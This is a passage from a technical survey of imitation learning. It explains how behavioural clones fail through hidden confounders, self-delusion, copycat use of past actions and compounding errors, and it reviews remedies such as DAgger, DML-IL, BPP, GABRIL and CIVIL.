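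An imitator trained by cloning may draw the wrong conclusion from its observations even when they reveal the context. In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) call this problem self-delusion and illustrate it with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. A two-round version shows what goes wrong.

A prize is behind one of two doors and stays there for both rounds. The expert knows where it is and opens the correct door each time. The imitator can only guess in round one, and it doesn't find out whether it guessed correctly. Before round two, it hears a sound from behind one of the doors. The sound comes from the correct door 80% of the time.

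In the records, the expert always opens the same door twice. A clone with memory therefore learns to repeat its first choice and ignore the sound. It is right half the time in round two, the same as in round one.

In terms of probabilities, the clone calculates

P(door | guess, sound) ∝ P(guess | door) · P(sound | door)

The first factor on the right is the expert's policy. Because the expert never opens the wrong door, the imitator assigns probability 1 to its own first guess being correct. This inference would be sound if the expert had made the first choice, but the imitator made it without any information about which door was correct.

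The imitator should instead treat its guess as an intervention, which reveals nothing about the prize:

P(door | do(guess), sound) ∝ P(sound | door)

If it then opens the door the sound came from, it is right 80% of the time. (Ortega and colleagues have the imitator choose each door with the probability that it is the right one, which would succeed 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time.)

Vuorio's icy road example has the same structure. The self-driving car starts at normal speed because it has no information about the ice. In the records, drivers went that fast only when there was no ice, so the car treats its own speed as evidence that the road is safe.

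**Careful experts are harder to copy.** Vuorio and colleagues explain that the size of the problem depends on how much of the evidence comes from the expert's choices and how much from the environment. In the door example, a small change in the expert's accuracy can greatly change the clone's. Suppose the expert is right with probability q in each round, independently, and the clone opens whichever door it considers more likely to hide the prize. When its guess and the sound disagree, the clone compares odds of q/(1 − q) for the guess with odds of 4 for the sound. If the expert is right 79% of the time, the clone follows the sound and is right 80% of the time, but if the expert is right 81% of the time, the clone repeats its guess and is right 50% of the time.

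Swamy and colleagues found similar jumps in a game with five levers, one of which was correct. After each pull, the imitator received feedback that was sometimes wrong. A small change in the reliability of the feedback or of the expert could determine whether a clone eventually matched the expert. In one setting, the clone picked a lever at random and kept pulling it, so it had only a one-in-five chance of being right, even after 2,000 rounds of feedback. An imitator that did the same calculation but didn't count its own pulls as evidence matched the expert whenever the feedback carried any information.

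In a similar game by Ortega and colleagues, a clone can persist with a lever even when it fails to pay out. The expert pulls the best lever with probability 0.6 and each of the other four with probability 0.1. The best lever pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. If the clone counts its own pull as the expert's, the pull multiplies the odds that this lever is best, compared with any other, by 6. If the lever then fails to pay out, the odds fall to a third of that, which is still twice what they were before the pull.

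In two of three sample runs of 20 rounds, clones that reasoned this way settled on the wrong lever. In three other runs, the imitator treated pulls as interventions, tried more levers, and ended up mostly pulling the best one. Six runs are only an illustration, but the calculation explains the difference.

The same problem arises when a language model continues its own text. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food chatbot that guesses that cheeseburgers are on the menu and then treats its own statement as evidence that they are. They add that the effect should be small when the model's other observations already provide most of the relevant information.

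### Asking the expert, or practising

The most direct remedy is to let the imitator act during training and ask the expert what she would have done next. In the door game, the imitator guesses, hears the sound, and learns which door the expert would open in round two. Over many games, her answer agrees with the sound 80% of the time and with the imitator's guess only 50%, so the imitator learns to follow the sound. Ortega and colleagues call this counterfactual teaching and show that it leads the imitator to treat its past actions as interventions.

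Recordings can't replace the expert here. Suppose the imitator opens the left door in training, but the expert in the recording opened the right one. The recording doesn't show what she would have said after the imitator's choice. A different recording that starts with the left door doesn't help either, because the prize was behind the left door in that game. A larger set of recordings has the same problem. In 2021, Ortega and colleagues considered learning from recordings alone to be an open question.

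Vuorio and colleagues prove that it is possible under strong assumptions. The imitator needs infinitely many demonstrations of infinite length, each with a fixed context and with every action occurring infinitely often in every state. Each demonstration shows how the environment responds in one context and what the expert does there. When the imitator acts, it compares the responses it gets with those in each demonstration, without counting its own choices as evidence about the context. It then averages the experts' policies, giving more weight to the demonstrations that fit best.

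A perfect expert violates the last assumption because, if she never opens the wrong door, her demonstrations can't show what happens when someone does. The lever-pulling expert satisfies the assumption because she tries every lever now and then.

In the paper's practical method, the imitator explores instead, which requires access to the environment but not to the expert. A self-driving car would practise on many different days and learn how its responses to braking and steering depend on a hidden condition. It would then estimate that condition for each of the expert's recorded drives and learn what she does in each condition. On the road, it would estimate the condition in the same way. In simulated control tasks, the method did better than ordinary cloning and inverse reinforcement learning.

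Swamy and colleagues give a more general reason to train an imitator on situations that its own actions produce, either by asking the expert or by practising. The long-run average shortfall of an imitator trained this way is at most the error that remains after a long time, multiplied by the performance lost in recovering from a mistake. For an imitator trained only on the expert's recordings, the upper bound instead adds up all its errors from the start. They prove that in some problems such an imitator does perform that badly.

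They also tested this on simulated runners that had to keep to a speed known only to the expert. Giving a clone the last five steps as a memory made it perform worse, while an imitator that could ask the expert suffered no such sharp drop. (Memories of past actions can also mislead a clone when nothing is hidden from it.)

### Both kinds of influence at once

The airline has to deal with the holidays and the operating costs together. Shao and colleagues combine a memory with instrumental variables in a method called DML-IL. Let h_t be everything recorded up to step t, including the current state. The imitator's target is the expert's choice, averaged over whatever privileged information the history leaves uncertain:

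π(h_t) = E[expert's intended action | h_t]

A clone with the same history would learn the average recorded action instead, which includes noise. To remove it, Shao and colleagues assume that the noise adds to the action and that noise k steps apart is independent. They use the history up to k steps ago as the instrument and look for a policy that satisfies

E[a_t − π(h_t) | h_(t−k)] = 0

DML-IL first trains a model to generate the last k steps from the older history. It then fits the policy to these generated histories and actions, whose noise is new. Its assumptions about noise let it avoid Ruan and colleagues' impossibility result for hidden confounders that act at every step.

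Shao and colleagues prove that the expert's total reward over T steps exceeds the imitator's by at most

T² (c · ε · ν + 2δ)

Here ε is the imitator's remaining error in solving the equation, ν measures how weak the instrument is, c measures how sensitive the noise distribution is to a shift in the action, and δ limits how much privileged information the history does not reveal. More data can reduce ε but not δ. If δ is zero, the bound is the same as the one Swamy and colleagues proved for noise alone.

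The limit is too loose to guarantee much for long tasks. If the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, the total shortfall can't exceed T anyway, so the formula is informative only when the expression in brackets is below 1/T. For the 500-step tasks in the paper's experiments, the expression would have to be below 0.002.

The experiments used a ticket-pricing simulation and three simulated walking or running robots with a changing target speed that only the expert could see. Each imitator learned from 40 demonstrations. Ordinary clones, with or without memory, did little better than random policies. ResiduIL, which handles only the noise, did better, and DML-IL did best. DML-IL's advantage shrank as the noise lasted longer. At 20 steps, DML-IL did about as well as ResiduIL in the pricing task, because a history that old revealed little about current demand.

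The researchers set up these tasks to suit the method. In the pricing task, the noise in the recorded actions had a standard deviation of 1, while the expert's intended actions all lay between −1 and 1, so it isn't surprising that clones failed. In the robot tasks, they rescaled the recorded positions by the target speed so that the speed could be inferred from the history. The results show that the method can separate the two influences when its assumptions hold, but they don't show how often real recordings meet those assumptions.

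The engineer also has to choose k, and Shao and colleagues acknowledge that data generally can't confirm the choice. They tested what happens when k is too small by giving DML-IL the wrong value in tasks where the correct one was 10. A score of 1 is the performance of an expert without noise, and 0 is that of a random policy:

| Assumed k | Running robot | Ticket pricing |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (correct) | 0.72 | 0.62 |
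| 8 | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| 6 | 0.69 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.07 |

The robot's score hardly changes until k falls to 5, where the score drops by half, while the pricing score declines steadily. Too large a k is safer than too small a k, because an older history is still a valid instrument, though a weaker one. Shao and colleagues warn that the method is unsuitable where noise doesn't simply add to the action, as is typical in healthcare.

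DML-IL does not prevent self-delusion. Its policy averages over what a history would imply about the hidden influences if the expert had produced it, but when the imitator acts, the history contains the imitator's own actions. In the door game, it would learn to repeat its first guess, just as an ordinary clone does. This problem may have mattered less in the robot tasks because the positions revealed the target speed.

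The windy mazes of Tagor and colleagues also combine the two influences, since only the expert knows which way the robot's body faces. Their new methods leave out the misleading compass and let the imitator practise in the maze. In one version, the imitator receives a reward of 1 for each of the expert's recorded steps and 0 for each of its own, so it learns to seek out situations like the expert's. Across all the tasks, the new methods reached about 90% of the expert's success rate on average, while methods that ignored the causal diagram almost never succeeded. Because the imitator doesn't know which way the robot faces, these mazes don't meet the conditions for exact imitation, so the 90% is an experimental result with no theoretical guarantee.

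## Same features available, different features used

An imitator can fail even when it has all the expert's features available. The network that braked only when the dashboard indicator lit up could have used the human driver's features, but it used the indicator instead, so premise 3 did not hold.

The indicator misled the network by showing what the driver had done a moment earlier. Braking lasts for many frames of video, so a driver who was braking in the last frame is nearly always still braking in this one.

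### Copying the last action

Suppose a recording contains 1,000 frames. The driver brakes exactly when a pedestrian is ahead, which happens ten times, for 20 frames each time. The frames divide up like this:

| | Pedestrian ahead (driver brakes) | No pedestrian (driver doesn't brake) |
|---|---|---|
| Braking in the previous frame | 190 | 10 |
| Not braking in the previous frame | 10 | 790 |

The rule "repeat the last action" is wrong only in the ten frames where braking starts and the ten where it stops, so it predicts the driver's action 98% of the time. But an imitator that follows this rule on the road never starts to brake.

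The rule "brake for pedestrians" makes no mistakes in the recording, but training might not find it, because recognising a pedestrian in an image is much harder than reading an indicator light. Suppose that at some stage of training, the network judges correctly whether a pedestrian is ahead in 97% of frames, with errors spread at random. If it relied on these judgements alone, it would make 30 mistakes, ten more than if it repeated the last action.

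An imitator that combines the two features and always takes the likelier action makes 16 mistakes in the recording, fewer than with either feature alone, but it still never starts to brake on the road. In the 800 frames that follow a frame without braking, the network detects a real pedestrian in about 10 and a nonexistent one in about 24. The driver therefore brakes in only 29% of the frames with a detection, so not braking remains the likelier action.

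Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, call this the copycat problem. They expect it to arise when an expert's successive actions are strongly correlated and the imitator can work out the last action from what it observes. This can happen without an indicator light, because two successive camera frames can show whether the car is slowing down. In their example, a car waits at a red light. A copycat mispredicts only the frame in which the driver sets off, but if it drove the car, it would wait forever.

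The copycat problem is one form of causal confusion, which can also involve features that reveal nothing about the last action.

### The early experiments

De Haan and colleagues tested whether extra information of this kind harms imitators. They used MountainCar, in which a car has to build up momentum to climb out of a valley; Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot; and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. One group of imitators received the expert's previous action as an input, which in the Atari games was a symbol drawn on the screen. The other group received random noise in its place or, in the Atari games, the unaltered screen. Both groups had the same network designs and demonstrations.

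All the imitators predicted the expert's actions almost perfectly on demonstrations they had not trained on. The rewards of imitators that didn't receive the previous action approached the expert's as the number of demonstrations grew. Imitators that did receive it needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. In Pong, they predicted the expert's actions better than the other imitators but played worse.

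The researchers added the misleading feature deliberately, so these tests don't show that it occurs naturally. For evidence of that, they reproduced results by Wang and colleagues, who trained networks to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. One network received the car's recent positions along with the current view, and the other did not. Lower perplexity means better prediction of the expert's actions:

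| | Perplexity | Distance | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With history | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
| Without history | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 | 3.38 |

The network with the history predicted better but drove worse. This fits causal confusion, though the table doesn't show which feature the network relied on.

Wen and colleagues looked for more direct evidence by training clones on pairs of successive observations in six simulated robot tasks. They then measured how well a separate network could predict each action from the nine before it. In every task, the clone's actions were easier to predict from its previous actions than the expert's were. The larger this difference was, the less reward the clone tended to earn. Some clones controlling Half-Cheetah, a running robot, never moved it from its resting position.

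### Does it still happen?

These experiments date from 2019 and 2020, and many robot policies now avoid the copycat problem by having no memory. *BPP* (Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best-performing robot policies typically use only the current observation, because adding past observations often makes them worse.

Leaving out the history is one solution, but it removes information that some tasks require. In one task, a robot has to put two lemons in a bowl and then press a button, but each lemon becomes invisible once it is in the bowl. A robot without a memory can't know how many it has put in.

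When the researchers gave modern policies a history, the policies did less badly in simulation than older work suggested they would. The researchers attribute this partly to action chunking, in which the policy predicts a sequence of future actions instead of only the next one. Chunking might help because, in the driving example, the last action predicts very well what the driver will do in the next frame but predicts poorly what the driver will do 50 frames later, when any current braking will have ended.

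Chunking reduced the problem but did not remove it. In another task, a robot had to enter a seven-digit password, and the researchers checked how well the policy's internal features encoded the number of buttons already pressed. For policies that predicted 10 actions at a time, the error was 7.2 times as large on the policy's own attempts as on the expert's recordings. For those that predicted 50, it was 2.9 times as large.

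Sobol Mark and colleagues then tried to make the policy use the right feature by training it to report the number of buttons pressed. This made its count more accurate on the expert's recordings, but on its own attempts the count's accuracy fell from 86% to 18%, and the robot's success rate fell from 56% to 19%. They conclude that the main problem is coverage, because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length and near-perfect demonstrations contain very few of them. A policy can learn to count correctly in those few histories by using cues that don't work in others.

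Their own method, BPP, gives the policy only a few key moments from the past, such as each press of a button. A vision-language model, which can answer questions about images, picks out these moments. Many different histories then look the same to the policy, so the demonstrations cover more of the situations it will meet. On real robots, BPP had a 70% higher success rate than the best alternative. However, someone has to specify what counts as a key moment for each task.

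Some recent policies give past actions too little weight, the opposite fault to a copycat's. *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction* (2025) found that modern policies' actions depend less on their past actions than the expert's do in the demonstrations. Long histories still often reduced the policies' performance.

*Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (2025) still describes copying as a significant challenge for self-driving cars. One remedy it mentions is hiding the car's past positions in half of the training examples.

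Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) ran a version of the Atari test in *GABRIL*. They recorded people playing 15 games and trained ordinary clones with and without the previous action shown on the screen. Showing the previous action lowered the clones' scores in all 15 games, by amounts ranging from 1% in Freeway to 64% in DemonAttack.

### Why doesn't training find the right features?

The theorem about shared inputs implies that an imitator that learned the exact probabilities would ignore the last action. In the driving example, the probability of braking is 1 when a pedestrian is ahead and 0 when the road is clear, whatever the driver did a moment earlier. These failures must therefore arise because the imitator doesn't learn the exact probabilities.

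One reason an imitator can use different features from the expert is that both strategies usually produce the same action. Only 20 of the 1,000 frames distinguish "repeat the last action" from "brake for pedestrians", so a network that gets all 20 wrong loses only 2 percentage points of accuracy.

Sometimes there are no informative cases at all. Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues (2025), in *CIVIL*, describe a robot that learns to pick up a coffee cup from demonstrations in which a bowl always stands beside the cup. Suppose the bowl is always 20 centimetres to the left. The robot could learn to reach for

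w × (cup's position) + (1 − w) × (bowl's position + 20 cm)

Every value of w fits the demonstrations perfectly. If w is 0.5 and someone moves the bowl 10 centimetres, the robot misses the cup by 5 centimetres. More demonstrations with the same arrangement would not help, because they would fit every value of w too.

A statistical test may not identify which features cause the expert's actions. De Haan and colleagues measured how much information each feature carried about the expert's action in MountainCar. The previous action, which the expert ignored, carried 0.654 bits, more than one of the two real causes (0.377) and slightly less than the other (0.707).

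Standard methods of causal discovery try to remove such misleading associations by holding the common causes fixed, here the previous state and action. When the researchers did this, all three figures fell below 0.03 bits. By this test, none of the features would have appeared to affect the expert. The figures fell because, in a simulator without randomness, the previous state and action completely determine the current state, so the current state adds no further information.

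Changing a feature and seeing how the expert responds would settle the question. De Haan and colleagues prove that, if no influences cancel out, an imitator that would respond to every such change exactly as the expert does must have the same causes for its actions. Premise 3 is therefore necessary for matching the expert's choices in the strong sense, which includes situations nobody demonstrated, but not for matching them in the recorded situations, where w can take any value.

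### Confusion about causes, or too little data?

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, deny that this is a causal problem. De Haan and colleagues had called the previous state and action a confounder because they affect both the current features and the expert's next action. Spencer and colleagues reply that all these variables are recorded, and that they could find no true confounder in the experiments. Ordinary cloning would recover the expert's policy if it had unlimited data covering every situation, as Zhang and colleagues' theorem implies.

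They attribute the problem to ordinary covariate shift, made worse by feedback. The imitator makes some errors because it has too little data or its model is too simple to represent the expert's policy. These errors are concentrated in situations where a highly predictive feature, such as the last action, predicts the wrong action. When the imitator acts, its own choices determine that feature, so it encounters those situations much more often than the expert did.

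Spencer and colleagues distinguish three levels of difficulty:

- **Easy:** the model can represent the expert's policy exactly, so enough data will solve the problem.
- **Hard:** the model can't represent the policy, and the imitator reaches situations the expert never visited. Someone then has to ask the expert what to do in them.
- **In between:** the model can't represent the policy exactly, but the expert at least occasionally visits every situation the imitator will reach.

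They suspect that many real tasks fall in between, and they propose a family of algorithms called ALICE for these tasks. ALICE runs the imitator in a simulator to see which situations it gets into, then corrects the training for the difference between those situations and the expert's.

A simple correction of this type works in the driving example. In 200 of every 1,000 frames, an imitator that never brakes has a pedestrian ahead and did not brake in the previous frame. The recording contains only 10 such frames, so the engineer counts each one 20 times. Repeating the last action now counts as 200 mistakes, while relying on the 97% accurate view of pedestrians still counts as about 30. The imitator therefore learns to rely on the view of pedestrians. Because the new imitator will encounter different situations, the engineer may need to repeat the process. She needs a good simulator, but she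 doesn't need rewards or further help from the driver.

The correction can't help the robot with the bowl. Its records contain no cases where the bowl is anywhere else, so the engineer has nothing to count more heavily.

The practical question in the dispute is whether a hidden confounder is present. Tagor and colleagues show that if there is one, reweighting the data can't correct for it. In their example, the imitator chooses a route only once, so it can't drift into unfamiliar situations. The records contain every relevant situation, but a hidden influence distorts the relationship between what the imitator sees and what the expert does. This distortion is present in every frame, so it remains however the engineer weights them. It is also easy to miss because, under the original conditions, two confounded imitators score 0.721 and 0.688 against the expert's 0.750, differences comparable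 to the noise in the evaluation. Spencer and colleagues agree that a hidden confounder would cause failure even with unlimited data.

Spencer and colleagues seem to be right about the brake light, since the theorem holds and nothing in the example is hidden. The password results also support them, because telling the policy which feature mattered made things worse when the data covered too few histories. But collecting more data helps little when the number of histories grows exponentially, and the causal description helps an engineer choose which data to collect. Pedestrians have the same relationship to the correct action whoever is driving, but the brake light's relationship to it changes because the light depends on the driver's own earlier choices.

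### Trying out sets of features

The remaining option is to find out which features the expert used. Each way of doing this needs some information that ordinary demonstrations lack.

The method of de Haan and colleagues needs either a reward for each attempt at the task or an expert who can answer questions. The version with rewards works as follows:

1. Train one network on the demonstrations while hiding a random set of features each time, with a list of the visible ones as an extra input. The network then contains a policy for every possible set.
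2. Pick a set, let its policy attempt the task, and record the total reward.
3. Estimate a weight for each feature, which measures how much including it raises the reward.
4. Pick the next set at random, favouring features with high weights, and repeat from step 2.
5. At the end, keep the set that the weights favour most.

Suppose the only features are the pedestrian and the indicator. The policy that uses only the pedestrian gets a reward of 100. The other three get 20, even the one that uses both features, because it follows the indicator. Including the pedestrian raises the average reward from 20 to 60, and including the indicator lowers it from 60 to 20. The weights are +40 and −40, so the method keeps only the pedestrian. With 20 features, the method estimates only 20 weights instead of trying every possible set. This shortcut assumes that the features' contributions to the reward are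 roughly additive.

In the version with an expert, the engineer looks for situations where the candidate policies disagree most and asks the expert what to do there. She then scores each set of features by how well its policy predicts the expert's answers.

Using rewards, the method found the correct causes in MountainCar and Hopper, and after dozens of attempts its policies did nearly as well as imitators that had never seen the previous action. Asking the expert questions closed only part of the gap in those tasks, but it worked better than the same number of questions in DAgger, a standard method in which the expert labels the situations the imitator gets into. In the Atari games, rewards helped but asking the expert questions didn't.

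The method also needs features that it can switch on and off separately. Atari screens are just pixels, so the researchers first trained another network to summarise each screen in 30 or 50 numbers, ideally with each number capturing one aspect of the game. When they deliberately mixed the features in MountainCar, the results got worse. Wen and colleagues later found that the method did no better than ordinary cloning on any of the four robot tasks they tried it on, which they attributed to the difficulty of separating the features.

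### Removing the last action

Wen and colleagues assume that the engineer already knows the last action is the misleading feature. She can't delete it, because it is implicit in the observations. Removing all information about it would also remove most of the information about the next action, because the two are usually the same.

They therefore remove only the information about the previous action that the next action doesn't share. One network summarises the recent observations, and a second chooses the action from this summary. A third network, the adversary, predicts the previous action from the summary and the expert's correct next action. They train the first network to make this prediction fail. Because the adversary already receives the next action, removing information about that action from the summary would not make the prediction worse. A further penalty limits unnecessary information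 in the summary.

The method needs only the demonstrations, and it earned more than ordinary cloning from the same observations in all six robot tasks. These are the average rewards in three of them:

| | Ordinary clone | With the last action removed | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 592 | 1,296 | 2,428 |
| Hopper | 293 | 1,086 | 1,780 |
| Humanoid | 565 | 671 | 4,963 |

In Hopper, the researchers also tested the adversary without the further penalty. The resulting policy scored 683, more than twice the ordinary clone's score, although its error in predicting the expert's next action was about ten times as large.

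The improvement was much smaller in Humanoid, and the researchers report that it was not yet significant when the imitator learned from images. The method also doesn't protect against misleading features the engineer hasn't thought of, such as the bowl.

### Varying the starting point

The method in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) requires the engineer to control how each demonstration begins. It doesn't require rewards, questions to the expert, or prior knowledge of which feature is misleading.

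Suppose she starts every drive in a randomly drawn situation, with pedestrians at random distances. She keeps a feature of the first frame if something she set is statistically related both to that feature and to one of the driver's first few actions. The distance to a pedestrian affects both how the pedestrian appears in the frame and how the driver brakes, so she keeps the pedestrian. The indicator in the first frame is unrelated to anything she set, so she removes it from the imitator's inputs.

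Starting at random matters because everything in a later frame has a shared past, which makes almost everything correlate with everything else. The first frame has no such past because the engineer drew it at random.

Pfrommer and colleagues prove that with unlimited demonstrations, and under some technical assumptions, this test almost never discards a feature that the expert uses. One assumption is that the expert follows the same policy at every step, so the first moments of a demonstration are typical. The test may still keep some irrelevant features. It would probably keep the bowl if the engineer moved the cup and bowl together, but if she placed them independently, the demonstrations would show that the bowl doesn't matter.

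They tested the method on a simulated two-jointed arm and a simulated cart that balances a pole. In both, a coloured mark in the corner of the image showed the previous action. The resulting imitators clearly outperformed ordinary clones and came close to imitators for which a person had covered the mark. On the arm they still did worse than those imitators, probably because the features were not fully separated. Both simulations are small, and the engineer had to know the underlying state of each system.

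### Watching where the expert looks

People tend to look at what matters for the task, so an eye tracker can provide evidence about which features they use. During training, GABRIL compares the image regions that most strongly activate the network with the regions where the human was looking, and penalises the difference. It needs the eye tracker only while the expert is demonstrating.

Banayeeanzade and colleagues collected 1,160 minutes of Atari play and 71 minutes of simulated driving. Averaged over the 15 games, GABRIL scored 13.0% higher than ordinary cloning on the normal screens and 27.1% higher when the screen also showed the previous action. In the driving simulator, its score improved by 8.2% on familiar routes and 8.5% on new ones. They trained only one model per method in the simulator, so some of the improvement there could be luck.

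Gaze undid only part of the harm caused by showing the previous action on the screen in the games. With the action shown, GABRIL scored higher than the ordinary clone in 14 of the 15 games, but in 11 it still scored lower than an ordinary clone that had never seen the previous action.

The researchers say GABRIL isn't designed for the copycat problem. Gaze shows which part of an image matters, so it can steer a network away from a symbol in the corner of the screen. But it can't show whether the expert cared about a pedestrian's present position or about the movement between frames that reveals the car's last action. People also look at things that don't affect their decisions, and the method assumes this is rare.

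### Asking demonstrators to mark what matters

CIVIL relies on demonstrators to indicate which features they use. Before showing a robot how to make coffee, a person sticks small printed markers on the cup and the coffee machine, and during the demonstration says things like "pick up the cup". Software then blacks out everything in the robot's images except the objects the person marked or mentioned. The robot learns its policy from these masked images and also learns to predict the markers' positions. A second network learns to extract the same features from ordinary images, so the robot needs no markers or instructions when it works alone.

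Dai and colleagues tested this in simulation with a robot arm picking up a red block. In the demonstrations, the block was always on the left or right side of the table. After 120 demonstrations, CIVIL almost always picked up the block from the middle, while the other methods succeeded there less than 20% of the time. When the block was on the left or right, CIVIL succeeded more than 80% of the time and the others more than 50%.

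Some of this advantage may come from additional data. For this task, CIVIL also learned from images of randomly arranged scenes, labelled with the block's position but without demonstrated actions. CIVIL may have learned from these images how to locate the block in the middle of the table, which is different from learning that the block is what matters.

In a study with real users, attaching the markers took less than 15 seconds, and people needed less time overall to train the robot because it learned from fewer demonstrations. The markers also provide information that no number of demonstrations with the bowl beside the cup could. However, demonstrators can mark only what they know they are using. If a driver unknowingly judges her speed partly by the sound of the engine, she won't mention it, and an eye tracker won't detect it either.

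## Errors that accumulate with the right features

Premise 4 can fail even if the imitator uses exactly the features the expert uses and nothing hidden affects either of them. The imitator has to estimate the expert's choices from a limited number of demonstrations, so it will get some wrong. In many uses of machine learning, such as spam filtering, small errors do little harm because a mistake about one message doesn't change which message arrives next. But a driver who takes a wrong turn has to make her next decision on a different street.

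### What a 1% error rate can cost

Suppose an imitator drives a delivery route with 100 decisions, chooses wrongly in 1% of the situations along it, and loses one point for each wrong decision. If someone put it back on the route after every mistake, it would lose one point per delivery on average (100 × 0.01). But a wrong turn may take it into streets that no recording covers, and in the worst case every later decision is wrong too.

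A first mistake at step t then costs T − t + 1 points, where T is the number of steps. Let ε₁, ε₂ and so on be the probabilities of a mistake at each step of the expert's route, and let ε be their average. The expected loss is at most

T · ε₁ + (T − 1) · ε₂ + … + 1 · ε_T ≤ T · (ε₁ + … + ε_T) = T²ε

Ross and Bagnell (2010) proved in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the loss can grow in this way with the square of the number of steps. With T = 100 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 100 points, which is every point in the episode. On a route with 10 decisions and the same ε, the bound is one point.

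The actual loss depends on where the imitator makes its mistakes. If it is equally likely to go wrong at every step and never recovers, it loses about 37 points on average. If it always turns the wrong way out of the depot, it never delivers a parcel and loses all 100 points, even if it agrees with the expert in the other 99% of the recorded situations.

### Asking about the imitator's own situations

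The imitator gets lost because its training covered only the expert's situations. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, introduced DAgger (short for dataset aggregation) to collect the missing data:

1. Train a clone on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the clone act, and record the situations it gets into.
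3. Ask the expert what she would do in each of them.
4. Add her answers to the data, train a new clone on everything, and repeat from step 2.
5. Keep the clone that performs best in a final check.

To see why this helps, let ε now be the error rate in the situations that the imitator itself reaches. Let u be the most that one mistake can cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Start with the expert making every decision, then let the imitator make the first one, then the first two, and so on. Each change adds at most u times the probability of a mistake at that step, so the total loss is at most

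u · T · ε

If the expert can always get back on the route after losing three points, the bound for the delivery route is 3 instead of 100. If a mistake puts the van in a river, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than for ordinary cloning. DAgger also needs enough rounds of questions, and at least one available policy has to do well on all the data DAgger collects.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game whose track floats in space. A human demonstrated the steering. Ordinary clones kept falling off the track, and more demonstration laps didn't help because the laps were nearly all alike. After 15 rounds of DAgger, of about 1,000 examples each, the kart no longer fell off.

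In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. The clone trained on its demonstrations often got stuck against obstacles, a position that never occurred in those demonstrations. With DAgger, the clone also got stuck during training, but the planner then supplied the right action, and later clones learned to get free. DAgger helped even though the planner could read the game's internal state and the clones saw only features of the screen.

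The drawback is the expert's time. She has to answer questions about hundreds or thousands of situations she would never have got into herself.

### When a longer route does no extra harm

The quadratic bound assumes a known error rate, so it doesn't show how low an error rate cloning will reach with a given number of demonstrations. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues point out in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* that in Ross and Bagnell's own example of quadratic loss, a clone matches the expert exactly after one recorded episode. The example proves that a policy with a low error rate can do very badly, but cloning would not choose that policy.

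Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, work out when cloning avoids the quadratic loss. They assume that

- the expert's policy is among the candidates the imitator can learn,
- the imitator uses the same policy at every step,
- training uses the usual negative-logarithm loss, and
- the total reward for an episode can't exceed some limit R.

Suppose the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, and the engineer has 1,000 recorded drives and 1,000 candidate policies, one of which is the expert's. A candidate that would depart from the expert at some point in 1% of drives has a probability of 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004, of agreeing with all 1,000 recordings. Even if the other 999 candidates were all this bad, the chance that any of them would agree with every recording is below 5%. The engineer can therefore be 95% confident that any candidate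 that fits all the recordings departs from the expert in fewer than 1% of drives.

The number of decisions in a drive doesn't appear in this calculation. A longer drive gives the imitator more chances to go wrong, but it also gives the recordings more chances to expose a bad candidate. Until the first departure, the imitator meets the same situations as the expert, so the 1% applies to its own drives too. It loses at most R on those drives, so its average loss is below 0.01 × R. If all that matters is whether the parcel arrives, R is 1 and the loss stays below 0.01 however long the route is. If each of 100 decisions earns a point, R is 100 and the loss is below one point. In general, the loss is at most roughly proportional to

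R · log(number of candidates) / (number of demonstrations)

This is consistent with the quadratic bound. If an engineer learned from the same recordings only that the error rate per decision was below 1%, she would still have to allow for a loss of up to 100 points, because she would not be using the fact that the candidate got whole drives right.

Requiring the imitator to use the same policy at every step limits the number of candidates. If it could choose a separate policy from 1,000 candidates at each of 100 steps, there would be 1000¹⁰⁰ combinations, and the logarithm would be 100 times as large. The loss could then grow with the square of the number of steps again. Rajaraman and colleagues prove that, in this case, cloning over T steps with S possible situations and N demonstrations has a loss at most proportional to S · T² / N. If the imitator doesn't know how the environment responds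 to each action, no method does fundamentally better in the worst case, even one that can question the expert as DAgger does. The imitator can only guess in situations that never came up in training, and a wrong guess may be impossible to recover from. An imitator that knows exactly how the environment responds can reduce the loss to one that grows as T^1.5.

Foster and colleagues also find that, without further assumptions about the candidates, questioning the expert can't improve on cloning in the worst case. DAgger's success in the two games is consistent with this worst-case result. A kart that drifts towards the edge can steer back, and the demonstrations contained too few examples of how to do so. Rajaraman and colleagues say their own worst-case result doesn't mean cloning will beat other methods on the more structured problems that occur in practice.

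### When no candidate matches the expert

Eliminating bad candidates works only if a good one remains. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* discusses this guarantee for language models and notes that it requires strong assumptions about exactly how the demonstrator behaves. The kart example probably doesn't meet such assumptions, because its controller was a linear formula applied to the pixels of a small image, and a formula of that kind is unlikely to reproduce a human's steering exactly.

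Suppose the engineer has only two candidates for the delivery route:

- Candidate A always turns the wrong way out of the depot but agrees with the expert everywhere else on the route.
- Candidate B agrees with the expert completely on clear days but is wrong at every decision in fog, which affects 2% of drives.

A's error rate in the recordings is 1% and B's is 2%, so an engineer who counts wrong predictions will choose A. But A fails on every drive, while B fails on only 2% of them. More recordings would make her more certain that A has the lower error rate. If the expert's own policy were a third candidate, it would make no errors and she would choose it, as the theorem of Foster and colleagues implies.

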